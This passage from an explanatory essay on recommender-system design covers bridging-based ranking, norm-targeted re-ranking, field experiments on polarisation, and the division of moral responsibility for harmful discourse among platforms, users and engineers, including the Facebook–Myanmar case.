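The first note's average rating is 0.95 on the left and 0.15 on the right. The midpoint is 0.55, which is 0.35 above the baseline. The note beats the second one on raw votes only because the left has more raters. The third note's rating is 0.8 above the baseline, but it has no ratings from the right. Because of the heavier penalty, the system attributes only a sixth of that 0.8 to helpfulness. An earlier version of Community Notes required 84 per cent of ratings to be "helpful", and would have shown only the third note.

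In one Twitter survey, people who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41 per cent less likely to agree with a misleading tweet, compared with 22 per cent for notes chosen by the earlier rule. In a later, larger survey, the figure for bridging was 26 per cent.

### Ranking towards a stated norm

A company can also decide what kind of content it wants and push the ranking towards it. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, describe the usual procedure. Builders notice a problem such as clickbait, train a classifier on human-labelled examples, and adjust the ranking to show less of that content. The same procedure can promote good content. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024) did this with the comments under news articles, and readers found the reordered comments more respectful, trustworthy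 and interesting.

Newspapers have an older norm to work with, which is the editor's idea of a good mix of stories. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, propose a method called NAILS that moves a recommender towards such a mix without retraining it:

new probability = old probability × (target share of category ÷ current share of category)

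The software then rescales the results so that they add up to 100 per cent.

Suppose crime makes up 30 per cent of what the system recommends across all readers and the editor wants 20 per cent, while news makes up 15 per cent and the editor wants 30. The system multiplies the probability of a reader choosing each crime story by two thirds, and each news story by 2. If a reader has a 6 per cent chance of choosing a crime story and a 3 per cent chance of choosing a news story, the adjusted figures are 4 and 6, so the news story now ranks first. For a keener crime reader who starts at 12 and 3 per cent, the adjusted figures are 8 and 6, so the crime story still ranks first.

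Kruse and colleagues tested NAILS on past clicks from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*, whose publisher employs two of them. They treated the mix of articles that editors had made available as a guide to what editors wanted. Moving towards that mix made the system slightly better at predicting clicks, whereas giving every category an equal share generally made it worse. NAILS closed only about a tenth of the gap between individual readers' top ten articles and the editors' mix, while an older method, CaliRec, closed nearly nine tenths.

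### Five rankers on three platforms

The largest field test of such ideas is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. Chance assigned each person to the normal feeds or to one of five rankers:

- Uprank Bridging moves up posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
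- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also moves down insults and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaces political posts with ones that go against party stereotypes, such as a post about Texas producing more solar energy than California.
- Diverse Approval replaces political and social posts with ones that should appeal to both parties.
- Add News inserts stories from 95 credible outlets with a range of political views.

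For Diverse Approval, a language model scores each post from 1 to 5 for how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat would find it, and then does the same for an average Republican. A post needs at least 3 on both scores, and the ranker favours posts whose lower score is highest, so it would rank a post with two 4s above one with a 5 and a 3. Unlike in Community Notes, no actual Democrats or Republicans vote, and the researchers did not systematically check the model's predictions.

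Together, the five rankers reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Individually, only Add News and the ranker that moved toxic posts down had a statistically significant effect. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, so one might have reached statistical significance by chance. But all five estimated effects were in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar effect in their ten-day experiment.

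The rankers had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence, but people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (0.038 standard deviations). Two rankers, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, accounted for most of this decline. They replaced or diluted posts from accounts people followed with posts from accounts they didn't follow.

### Feeds that users choose

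Users could also pick the objective themselves. X already offers a time-ordered feed, and Bluesky lets people subscribe to feeds that other users built. Some reformers want every large platform to let users plug in "middleware", which is ranking software from other companies. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool by Kolluri and others that lets people reorder their feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness.

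But hardly anyone changes the settings. Most of the platforms Cunningham and colleagues consulted said only a few per cent of users used any control beyond following accounts. When Instagram's owner, Meta, let people hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72 per cent did so, but when it hid the counts by default, 35 per cent left them hidden. Prompts and more visible buttons can help, and one platform raised participation as much as tenfold.

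Even rarely used controls can improve everyone's feed. Facebook trained a model on people's clicks on the small cross that hides a post. Adding its predictions to the ranking raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3 per cent and cut viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 per cent.

### What the alternatives cost

A company may accept all this and still say that it can't afford to change. The evidence on use is mixed.

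| Change | Effect on engagement or retention |
|---|---|
| Time-ordered feed, Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Time down 20% and 10% over three months |
| Time-ordered feed, Twitter's long-term test group | About 38% fewer posts seen a day |
| YouTube moves "trashy" videos down | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks, but up after three months |
| Facebook removes several quality signals | Posts seen up about 0.4% after a month, but activity down after two years |
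| Ranking by predicted survey answers | Several platforms link at least one survey to better retention, but there are no clear public figures |
| Community Notes | 25–34% fewer likes and retweets for posts with notes; no figures on retention |
| The Challenge's five rankers combined | Facebook down 0.37 minutes a day, Reddit down 0.20, X up 0.32 |
| Diverse Approval alone | Less time on X, no clear change on Facebook or Reddit |
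| NAILS | No test on live readers |

The hypothetical platform from the first section, which earns $100,000 a day from half an hour of use, would lose $20,000 a day if a time-ordered feed cut time spent by a fifth. A change like the one on Facebook in the Challenge would cost it about $1,200 a day, and one like the change on X would earn it about $1,100 a day. The real effect could be larger, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and most people use social media on phones.

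The rows on quality signals are more awkward for the companies. Platforms commonly test a change for a week or two, but YouTube's change was still reducing watch time after three weeks. A company that relied on short tests could have rejected an improvement that later made up the loss. Lost revenue is therefore a poor excuse for a company that hasn't run the longer test, though a better one for a company that has already adopted the profitable improvements and must now choose between users' interests and its own. The rise in time spent on X suggests that not every platform has reached that point.

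### Imposing values on the user

Critics often call these alternatives paternalistic. Someone who opens X to read furious posts about the other party may not want a feed designed to make them more tolerant. A participant quoted in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) thought people should work out for themselves what is right or wrong, and not be told through a feed. The worse experiences in the Challenge suggest that some users do lose something when they are given feeds that others think are good for them.

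The objection is weak against survey ranking, which asks users what they value. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that clicks are a poor guide to what people want to want. If so, asking people respects their autonomy more than tracking their behaviour does.

Giving people what they want on reflection might still harm them. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) ask whether a platform should refuse dieting videos to someone whose behaviour suggests an eating disorder, even if the person has asked for them. Refusing would be paternalistic, though perhaps justified. Reducing hostility is different because it is partly meant to protect the people whom hostile users might go on to abuse.

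A more serious worry is that technical choices can hide political ones. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose the survey question "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can test different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. So the company can game a random survey, even though outsiders can't easily flood it with answers. Writers may also learn which kinds of post the model predicts people will rate well, just as they learned to provoke replies.

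Bridging requires choosing which divide to bridge. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the basic Community Notes model to 212.9 million ratings and found that raters disagree along at least two lines. One is left against right. The other seems to be trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, and X's system doesn't represent it separately. Among heavily rated notes that hardly divided left from right, X published 71.5 per cent of those that also caused little disagreement on the second line, but only 11.7 per cent of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may simply have been less helpful. But if a note about vaccines can be rated helpful by both left and right and still go unpublished because people who distrust health agencies reject it, someone should have to defend that result. The paper also cites simulations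 in which small coordinated groups of raters could manipulate which notes appeared.

### Building human values into the process

In their 2021 paper, Stray and colleagues object that builders fix problems one at a time, usually after they have spread. Builders also tend to notice the problems that affect their own social circles, and to solve them according to their own moral views. The paper makes four proposals:

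- Researchers should agree on measures of what a recommender does for people, borrowing from the well-being statistics that governments already use.
- Users and other affected people should help design and run the system.
- Recommenders should learn values through a continuing exchange in which users can say what they want, instead of inferring everything from passive scrolling.
- Platforms should give weight to considered judgements. They could show people a summary of what they watched last month and ask how well it matched their goals.

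For the second proposal, they describe a volunteer food delivery service. Drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped build a model of their own preferences, and the models then voted on how to match deliveries. Participants thought the result was fairer, and measurements showed that the distribution of food improved. The participants had conflicting interests, but they all knew what the service was for. A platform with a billion users would find it much harder to decide who should take part, and even harder to decide what the feed is for.

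More participation wouldn't remove the conflicts between values either. Stray and colleagues (2022) give the example of free expression and safety, since allowing people to say anything can leave others feeling threatened. Their own list of values came partly from a consultation with about 40 members of the Partnership on AI, an association of companies, universities and civil society groups, and users worldwide did not vote on it.

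### No neutral feed

If every alternative imposes somebody's values, leaving the ranking alone may look like the modest option. Seth Lazar, one of the two philosophers behind the argument about moral skill, rejects this in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. There are far more posts than anyone can read, so a platform's design always affects who gets attention.
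2. By distributing attention and setting the terms on which people communicate, platforms govern relations between their users.
3. Anyone who governs others must justify the ends they pursue, their right to decide and the way they use their power.
4. So platforms must justify how they distribute attention, and can't avoid this by claiming not to intervene.

Lazar compares a platform to an authority that decides which language a community speaks and can change it at any time. Such an authority would share responsibility for every deception its language made easier and every conversation it made impossible. Telling it not to interfere with speech would be useless, because every version of the language interferes in some way.

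He calls the aim "communicative justice", meaning that platforms should promote the interests that communication serves, such as being heard, learning, acting together and holding powerful people to account, and should share the benefits and burdens fairly. He thinks people with very different politics could accept these aims, though he admits they will disagree about, for instance, what counts as manipulation.

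Ranking by engagement is itself a decision, so a company can't defend it as hands-off. But this argument doesn't show that every ranking imposes values to the same degree. Lazar concedes that a time-ordered feed has one advantage, since nobody has to judge whose post is better. He rejects it because users would have to do the filtering themselves and platforms would lose the chance to bring people together around shared concerns. Someone who trusts platforms less than he does could accept his first three steps and still conclude that platforms should use as little of this power as they can.

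### Who should choose

Companies have the data and the engineers, but they also have a financial interest in what their platforms optimise. Lazar would let them govern for now if they pursue the right aims, because nobody else can yet.

Users are the obvious people to decide how they spend their own time, but their consent can't justify harm to people outside the platform. A user who picks the most hostile feed available doesn't suffer the harm it does to its targets. Lazar doubts middleware for this reason. Choices that suit each person can also add up to a bad result for everyone, as they did for the students who couldn't leave TikTok unless others left too.

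Participatory bodies could speak for the public, but companies may use them for show. Lazar's example is Meta's Oversight Board, which he thinks has made some good rulings, although Meta sets its remit and controls what happens to its decisions. Governments have a better claim to democratic authority, but people also need to be able to criticise them, and a minister who could adjust a platform's ranking weights would be tempted to hide news of a scandal. Lazar therefore wants democratic governments to set broad aims and leave daily decisions to independent public bodies like the BBC or to private companies whose profits no longer depend on engagement.

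Who should choose depends on who bears the consequences. Users should have the final say on matters that mainly affect them, such as how much sport or celebrity gossip they see. Few users change their settings, so the company chooses for most of them when it sets the default, and it should base that default on what users say they value after some thought. The public should set limits on harm to outsiders through legislation, and regulators should check the results rather than choose posts.

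None of this works if outsiders can't see what the ranking does. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) points out that anyone can reproduce Community Notes' decisions from public code and data. Andreou and Sirivianos, at a university in Cyprus, could therefore find the second divide without X's permission.

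## Are platforms or users responsible for harmful discourse?

When critics attack their feeds, companies often point out that people write the posts and other people share them, whatever the platform optimises. The critics answer that the company still decided who would see those posts. Following one invented post from start to finish helps clarify the dispute.

A man quarrels with the immigrant family who run a restaurant in his town. He posts the lie that they put rat poison in the food and says that somebody should drive them out. Sixty of his followers see the post. A woman with a larger following shares it without checking, and 3,940 more people see it. The platform's model predicts that the post will draw replies, so the software puts it in the feeds of another 96,000 people, who follow neither the man nor the woman. One of these readers drives to the restaurant that night and breaks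 its windows.

| | What they knew | What they could have done | What they gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The claim was false | Not posted it | 900 likes |
| Sharer | Nothing either way | Checked, or not shared it | A few new followers |
| Company | Nothing about this post, but that ranking for replies spreads many like it | Given replies less weight, or held the post back for a check | About $100 in advertising |
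| Reader | Breaking windows is a crime | Stayed at home | Nothing |

The $100 assumes one advertisement for every five posts, at half a cent each. The table has a row for the company that chose the ranking system's objective rather than for the system itself, because nobody can sensibly blame a ranking system.

The author told the lie but reached only sixty people by himself. The company supplied the other 96 per cent of the audience without any of its employees having read the post.

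### "It takes two to tango"

Nick Clegg (2021), in *You and the Algorithm*, objected to critics who portray users as victims of manipulative machines. Clegg, a former deputy prime minister of Britain, was then Facebook's vice-president for global affairs. He compared Facebook to a couple making dinner, where one partner buys the ingredients and the other decides what to cook. In his analogy, users choose their friends, pages and groups, and the algorithm ranks the posts from those sources.

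Clegg also argues that Facebook has no financial reason to promote extreme content, because advertisers don't want to appear beside it. He says hate speech accounts for only seven or eight of every 10,000 views. He adds that private messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp carry plenty of bad and polarising material without ranking anything, so people can't blame all of it on algorithms.

The dinner comparison suits a feed better when users have chosen its sources. Most of Facebook's feed in 2021 came from sources that users had chosen, but most of what appears on TikTok's main screen doesn't. The 96,000 strangers who saw the rumour hadn't chosen its source either.

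The argument about advertisers is weaker than it looks, because a company can keep advertisements away from a hateful post, as X's software does, and still sell the extra time that people spend arguing about it. A small share of views can also amount to a lot of hate speech. If a billion people each see 200 posts a day, seven or eight views in 10,000 is about 150 million views of hate speech daily.

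Hatred can spread on messaging apps without ranking, but that doesn't mean companies have no influence over how far it spreads. In 2018, after false rumours about kidnappers led mobs in India to kill more than twenty people, WhatsApp limited how many chats users there could forward a message to at once. In 2020 it restricted messages that people had already forwarded many times, and said that the spread of such messages fell by 70 per cent.

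Clegg accepts that Facebook's managers set the algorithm's parameters, and he doesn't claim that the company has no responsibility. He also accepts that individuals' free choices can add up to collective harm, and he wanted elected lawmakers to write more of the rules. Interviewing him about his essay for *Nick Clegg tries to reset the conversation*, Newton challenged his claim that Facebook's systems weren't designed to reward provocative content, pointing out that the pages with the most engagement often seemed very polarising. Clegg agreed that Facebook needed to publish more data about what was popular. Tech Policy Press' *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley's Myth of the Empowered User* objects to his picture of users as free to make informed decisions. Clegg partly concedes this in his essay, where he says that users have little insight into why they see a particular post.

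### When someone else acts freely

Clegg's view fits a familiar principle about responsibility. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that when someone freely and deliberately does harm, we normally treat that person as its cause, and not whoever gave them the opportunity. On this principle, the reader caused the broken windows, and the platform that showed him the post did not cause them any more than the garage that sold him petrol for the drive.

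A related argument is that adults have to judge for themselves what to believe. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in 1972 that a government can't justify restricting speech just because it might persuade people that some harmful act is worth doing. He later decided this was too strong. But even the original version limits only what governments may forbid. A company that declines to recommend a post to strangers hasn't silenced its author, whose followers can still read it.

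Hart and Honoré's principle also has an exception. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house left the door unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and a thief walked in and stole the owner's jewellery. The thief acted freely, but the English Court of Appeal still held the decorator liable for the loss, because the reason for locking a door is to keep thieves out.

So the reader's free act clears the company of responsibility only if the company had no duty to guard against people like him. The principle also doesn't apply to harm that occurs without any further act. If the restaurant's owner reads that her neighbours want her gone and is frightened, the author has already harmed her through a threat that the platform delivered.

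### A platform full of simulated users

If the same problems arose on a platform without an engagement algorithm, that would strengthen the case for blaming users. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, tried to find out whether they would by building an artificial platform with 500 users, each played by a language model. They based the users' biographies on respondents to a survey of American voters. At each of 10,000 steps, one user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow somebody. They ran the simulation five times.

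Three well-known problems appeared in the network. About 92 per cent of links joined people on the same political side. The top tenth of users had 75 to 80 per cent of all followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90 per cent of reposts. More partisan users also attracted slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11) and reposts (0.09).

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. However, half of each simulated timeline consisted of posts from strangers, and the software favoured posts with many reposts, which is a simple form of engagement ranking.

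One of the six reforms they tested is more informative because it showed the strangers' posts in chronological order instead. The most popular user's following fell from about 203 people to 56. Inequality fell from 0.83 to 0.51 on the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same number of followers and 1 means one person has them all. But users still sorted themselves by party just as much, and the link between partisanship and popularity grew stronger. So in this simulation, ranking caused much of the concentration of attention but not the political sorting.

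The other reforms did little or involved trade-offs. Favouring posts that showed empathy and reasoning raised the share of links between the parties from about 8 to 13 per cent and weakened the advantage of partisan users, but it slightly increased inequality.

Language models may also caricature partisans, and the simulation can't show whether real people would enjoy the redesigned feeds. Larooij and Törnberg call their findings a starting point. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) employs simulated users for a more modest purpose, comparing possible reforms before researchers test them on people.

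Even a perfect simulation of this kind wouldn't clear the companies of responsibility. Larooij and Törnberg think the trouble comes from how emotional reposting builds the network of followers, but companies chose to build their platforms around reposting and following. If the simulation is right, critics should examine that basic design as well as the ranking. Smaller changes may not be enough, since hiding repost and follower counts made little difference to the simulated network.

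### Selection as an act

The case for holding platforms responsible can rest on their role in distributing harmful content, even if they didn't write it. Someone who finds a poison-pen letter and pushes 96,000 copies through strangers' letterboxes is responsible for spreading it, although someone else wrote it. Lazar's argument that no feed is neutral supports the same point.

A defender can reply that nobody at the company picked out this letter. *The Debate on the Moral Responsibilities of Online Service Providers* (Taddeo and Floridi, 2015) reviews an earlier version of this dispute, which was about search engines. Introna and Nissenbaum compared search engines to publishers, which also select what people see under commercial pressure. Granka objected that newspapers decide case by case, whereas a search engine applies one algorithm to everything.

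That difference affects what the company knew about the post, but the company could still predict the results of its rule. An engineer who builds a road with a sharp bend can predict that several people will crash there each year, without knowing who they will be. Suppose a platform promotes ten million posts a day because they will draw replies, and one in 10,000 is a malicious rumour. It can expect to promote a thousand such rumours a day. A company with figures like these can't claim to be surprised by the results of its own rule.

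Ranking rules also affect what people write. After Facebook gave more weight to comments and reshares in 2018, some European political parties told the company that they had started posting more attacks, according to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021. One Polish party's staff estimated that negative posts had risen from 50 to 80 per cent of its output.

### How likes teach outrage

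Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues studied this kind of learning among ordinary users in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*. They used 26,000 tweets to train software to recognise moral outrage, which they define as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, and a wish to blame or punish someone. They then applied the software to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half of these people had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the Supreme Court, and the rest about staff forcibly removing a passenger from an overbooked United Airlines plane.

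When a person's outraged tweets got twice as many likes and shares as usual, that person expressed 2 to 3 per cent more outrage the next day. Someone who would otherwise have written 40 outraged tweets would write about 41. This estimate is adjusted for factors such as how often people tweeted and how many followers they had. The effect was smaller among people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked.

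People also expressed more outrage if the accounts in their network were politically extreme, whatever their own politics. But this could be because angry people choose to connect with extreme accounts.

In two experiments, each with 120 participants, people scrolled through 12 tweets from an imaginary network. Some participants saw nine tweets expressing outrage, while the others saw none. Everyone then chose 30 times whether to post an outraged tweet or a neutral one, with an incentive to collect as many likes as possible.

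In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average. Participants who had seen the angry feed chose outrage on their first turn by odds of about five to one, before receiving any likes. Those who had seen the calm feed favoured neutral tweets at first, but chose outrage more often as the likes came in. In the second experiment, participants with the calm feed got more likes for neutral tweets, and they learned to post more of them.

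Brady and colleagues' experiments show that rewards can change what people post, although the researchers had given participants a reason to chase likes. The researchers also measured only what participants expressed, so the participants may not have felt any angrier.

The likes come from other users, so the company isn't entirely responsible for this learning. But its ranking system determines how many people see a post, and so how many can like it. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* describes an earlier study by Brady's group, which found that tweets got about 20 per cent more retweets for each moral-emotional word they contained. If the effect compounds, a tweet with three such words would get about 73 per cent more retweets than one with none.

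Companies also decide what feedback authors see. *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression* points out that widely used platforms show authors how many people liked a post, but not how many disliked it. The man who invented the poison sees 900 likes and doesn't know that thousands of other readers found him contemptible.

### The duties of a gatekeeper

Taddeo and Floridi argue that a platform may be morally responsible for circulating what its users produce, even though it would be hard to hold it responsible for how they behave. They compare this to European bans on tobacco advertising. A television channel that broadcasts a cigarette advertisement is responsible for spreading a message likely to do harm, though not for its viewers' smoking or the tobacco industry's intentions.

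A platform has this duty because it is a gatekeeper, meaning that it controls access to something others depend on. The psychologist Kurt Lewin used the term in 1947 for the wives and mothers who decided what food reached the family table. Clegg's comparison with a couple making dinner therefore supports Facebook's case less than he intended, because the cook is also a gatekeeper by Lewin's definition.

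Taddeo and Floridi also discuss an argument by Anton Vedder, who distinguishes a duty to prevent future harm from responsibility for harm that has already happened. Vedder thinks platforms have the duty, and that responsibility for past harm comes with it. His view goes too far if it means a platform deserves blame whenever prevention fails. A lifeguard has a duty to prevent drowning, but doesn't deserve blame for a death that no reasonable effort could have stopped.

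A duty to prevent harm also gives companies a reason to remove posts, which threatens free speech. Taddeo and Floridi think platforms should respect a fair balance between safety and freedom, but shouldn't decide alone what that balance is. They cite as a warning the European "right to be forgotten", under which Google has to judge whether links to information about a person are still relevant enough to keep. They worry that this lets a private company decide these cases by itself, without the openness people expect of a court.

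### Trust between citizens

Some of the harm from hostile discourse may have no single author. Benton (2025), in *The Commodification of Attention, Distrust & Resentment*, uses the political philosophy of John Rawls to explain how engagement ranking could damage a democracy:

1. Citizens of a free society will always disagree about religion and how to live, so they need fair terms of cooperation that don't depend on agreeing.
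2. People will keep to those terms only if they trust that most others will do the same.
3. Ranking for engagement gives extra exposure to hateful and intolerant posts, because anger draws a response.
4. People who keep seeing such posts come to fear their fellow citizens and stop trusting them.
5. So ranking for engagement weakens the trust that a just society needs.

Rawls had in mind a limited kind of trust, the belief that one's opponents will respect everyone's basic rights even after they win an election. It doesn't require everyone to get along, and Benton accepts that people may have good reasons to distrust groups that threaten them.

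The third premise relies partly on research by Berger and Milkman into which *New York Times* articles readers e-mailed most. A one-standard-deviation increase in the anger an article evoked raised its odds of making the "most e-mailed" list by 34 per cent. But the same increase in awe raised the odds by 30 per cent, which suggests that a system designed to maximise sharing would favour awe-inspiring articles almost as much as angering ones. The Twitter audit by Milli and her co-authors is better evidence because it found extra hostility in an actual engagement ranking.

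Benton says the links between ranking and lost trust still need testing. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence for the fourth premise. It found that readers overestimate how outraged people who post are, especially readers who use social media a lot to learn about politics. In experiments, this mistake led people to overestimate how hostile and extreme whole groups were. The experiments on feeds and polarisation measured how warmly people felt towards the other party, not whether they trusted it to play fair.

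If Benton is right, blaming individual authors will miss this harm, because no single post destroys anyone's trust in half the country. A person who writes one angry message a week may be doing nothing wrong, but a feed that selects the angriest messages from millions of people can give its readers a false picture of one another. Only the company that runs the feed can see that whole picture and change it.

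### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. Soldiers and nationalist monks had spent years spreading hatred of the Rohingya, much of it on Facebook. In 2018 the *New York Times* reported that as many as 700 people had worked on the army's covert Facebook operation, which used fake accounts and pages about pop stars and other celebrities to attract an audience.

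A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Myanmar's top generals should face investigation for genocide. It called Facebook a "useful instrument" for people spreading hate, since most users there thought of Facebook as the internet. It also said the company had responded slowly and ineffectively. But it didn't say how much of the violence was due to Facebook. It wanted an independent investigation of that, and regretted that the company couldn't provide figures on hate speech in Myanmar.

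Facebook commissioned its own review from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, which reported in November 2018. The company accepted the finding that it hadn't done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. The recommendations were mostly about enforcing content rules and working with local groups, with little about ranking.

Amnesty International went much further in 2022, concluding that Facebook's algorithms had "proactively amplified" hatred of the Rohingya and that the company had substantially contributed to the abuses they suffered. Amnesty relied on interviews with Rohingya refugees and on leaked company documents. According to one from 2020, over 70 per cent of the views of a video featuring the anti-Muslim monk Wirathu came from automatic suggestions after other videos. This is direct evidence that recommendations spread such material in Myanmar,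 but it dates from three years after the massacres.

| Link in the chain | How well established |
|---|---|
| Soldiers and nationalists used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya | Firmly |
| Facebook received warnings and did too little | Firmly; the company has admitted doing too little |
| Ranking gave the posts a much larger audience before and during the violence | Probable, but no public data measure it |
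| The posts made people more willing to attack the Rohingya or tolerate attacks | Plausible, but nobody has measured the effect |
| There would have been less killing without engagement ranking | Unknown |

The last link is especially uncertain because the army organised the campaign, and soldiers under orders could have acted without being influenced by Facebook's recommendations. Hatred of the Rohingya was also much older than the platform, and earlier waves of violence had driven hundreds of thousands of them out of the country.

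The commanders and soldiers therefore bear the main responsibility for the killings. But their free choices don't excuse Facebook, just as a burglar's free choice doesn't excuse a decorator who leaves a house unlocked after the neighbours have warned him about burglars. Reuters reported in 2018 that researchers and activists had repeatedly warned the company since 2013, and that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing problem posts for it could speak Burmese.

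That makes the company to blame for neglect, whether or not its ranking caused any deaths. Amnesty's stronger charge depends on the algorithm's effect, which only the company's data could establish.

Rohingya refugees asked Facebook to pay for a $1 million education project in their camps. The company refused in 2021, saying that it didn't directly engage in philanthropy, but the refugees were asking it to make amends. If a company admits that it failed to stop people from using its service to incite violence, its responsibility for that failure is a better reason to help the victims than generosity.

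### What users owe one another

Users also have duties that go beyond telling the truth. In *On the Duty to Be an Attention Ecologist*, Aylsworth and Castro (2022) start from the idea that people owe it to themselves to be "digital minimalists", who use technology deliberately and in ways that don't conflict with their own ends. They argue that people also have a duty to promote digital minimalism in others. Parents and teachers have special duties of this kind because of their roles, and the argument also has consequences for employers and software developers.

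*The Duty to Promote Digital Minimalism in Others I* (Aylsworth and Castro, 2024) bases this duty on Immanuel Kant's principle of respect for humanity. It also answers an objection from Kant, who thought that nobody can have a duty to perfect another person, because part of being a good person is choosing your own ends, which nobody else can do for you. One possible reply is that you can protect someone's ability to choose without choosing for them. For example, a teacher can keep phones out of the classroom without telling the pupils what to care about.

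The duty could easily become too demanding, or an excuse to nag. Few people would want a friend to monitor their screen time. It seems reasonable to expect ordinary users not to send things meant only to provoke, and not to make friends feel guilty for replying late. The woman who shared the rumour failed at something more basic, because she told thousands of people that a family were poisoners when a phone call might have shown that this was false.

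It is harder to know what to expect of the people who replied. Many probably wrote to defend the family, but a model trained on their replies learns that such posts draw a response, so the next rumour may spread further. The people who replied don't deserve blame for this if they couldn't have known it would happen. A company that wants users to take more responsibility therefore has to tell them how their clicks and replies affect what it recommends.

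The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that everyone who takes part in a process that produces injustice shares a duty to help change it, but that those with more power over it, or more to gain from it, should usually do more. By this reasoning, a platform company should usually do more to limit the spread of rumours than a user with sixty followers, who can do very little, because the company can change within an afternoon what millions of people see.

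### Dividing blame

Disputes between platforms and users often assume that more blame for one means less for the other. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman calls this the "pie fallacy" because it treats responsibility as a pie of fixed size.

Compensation does work this way. If the restaurant's windows cost $3,000 to replace and the reader pays it all, nobody else has to pay for them. But blame depends on what each person knew, did and could have done. If it turns out that the company had ignored fifty complaints about similar rumours, the company deserves more blame, but the author doesn't deserve any less, because he still told the same lie for the same reasons.

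The fallacy would also let people escape blame by involving others. If a thousand users shared the rumour, each might claim a thousandth of the guilt, although each did the same thing as the woman who shared it alone. Clegg is right that platforms and users both contribute, but that doesn't mean each is only half responsible.

For this post, the author and the man who broke the windows deserve the most blame, because both knew they were doing wrong. The person who shared it was careless. The company is at fault for how it ranks posts in general, and how seriously depends on how much it knew about the effects of its ranking and how easily it could have reduced them. Its fault may be less serious than the author's malice in any single case, but it may have promoted a thousand similar posts the same day.

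## Can individual designers, engineers and executives be blamed?

Even if the company was at fault for spreading the restaurant rumour, it isn't clear that any of its employees deserves blame. None of them decided to spread it. An engineer built the model that predicts replies, a data scientist tested it, a manager set a target for comments and an executive approved the launch. Each can truthfully say that the result also depended on the others.

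### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 paper about government officials. So many people contribute to an official decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Thompson thought we should ask what each person contributed, knew and could have done. If we blame whoever is in charge, we may blame someone who knew nothing about the decision. If we blame everyone equally, we treat a clerk who objected like the minister who overruled her.

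The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to computing in 1996, as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, returns to these barriers. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Programming errors, missing safety hardware, obscure error messages and the manufacturer's slow response to complaints all contributed.

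Ruofan Ding, who helped build TikTok's recommendation engine from 2020 to 2024, described a similar division of labour in a BBC investigation that MyJoyOnline republished. He said the engineers saw each post as just a number and relied on safety teams to remove harmful ones, much as the people who build a car's engine rely on others to build the brakes. That is reasonable as long as the safety teams are effective. But Ding also said he began to see more borderline posts as TikTok kept updating its algorithm, and an engineer who notices this has a reason to ask whether the safety teams are still removing harmful posts effectively.

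### Can the company itself be to blame?

Some philosophers think a company can deserve blame in its own right. Peter French argued in 1979 that a company has intentions of its own because it has procedures for turning its members' contributions into decisions. Christian List and Philip Pettit added in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group's decision can differ from its members' views.

| Manager | Is the harm serious? | Is the cost small? | Drop it? |
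|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The company drops the feature if the managers vote on the two reasons, but keeps it if they vote only on the conclusion. All three may have voted honestly, so if the result is bad, the fault may lie in how the company makes decisions.

Manuel Velasquez, who later helped develop the argument that platforms wrongly addict their users, claimed in "Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do" that only people can form intentions and act on them. He warned that holding the company responsible lets the people who acted escape blame. This danger is real, but we can avoid it without settling whether companies have intentions. A company can owe its victims compensation and better procedures while its managers still deserve blame for what they did.

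### Taking part without making a difference

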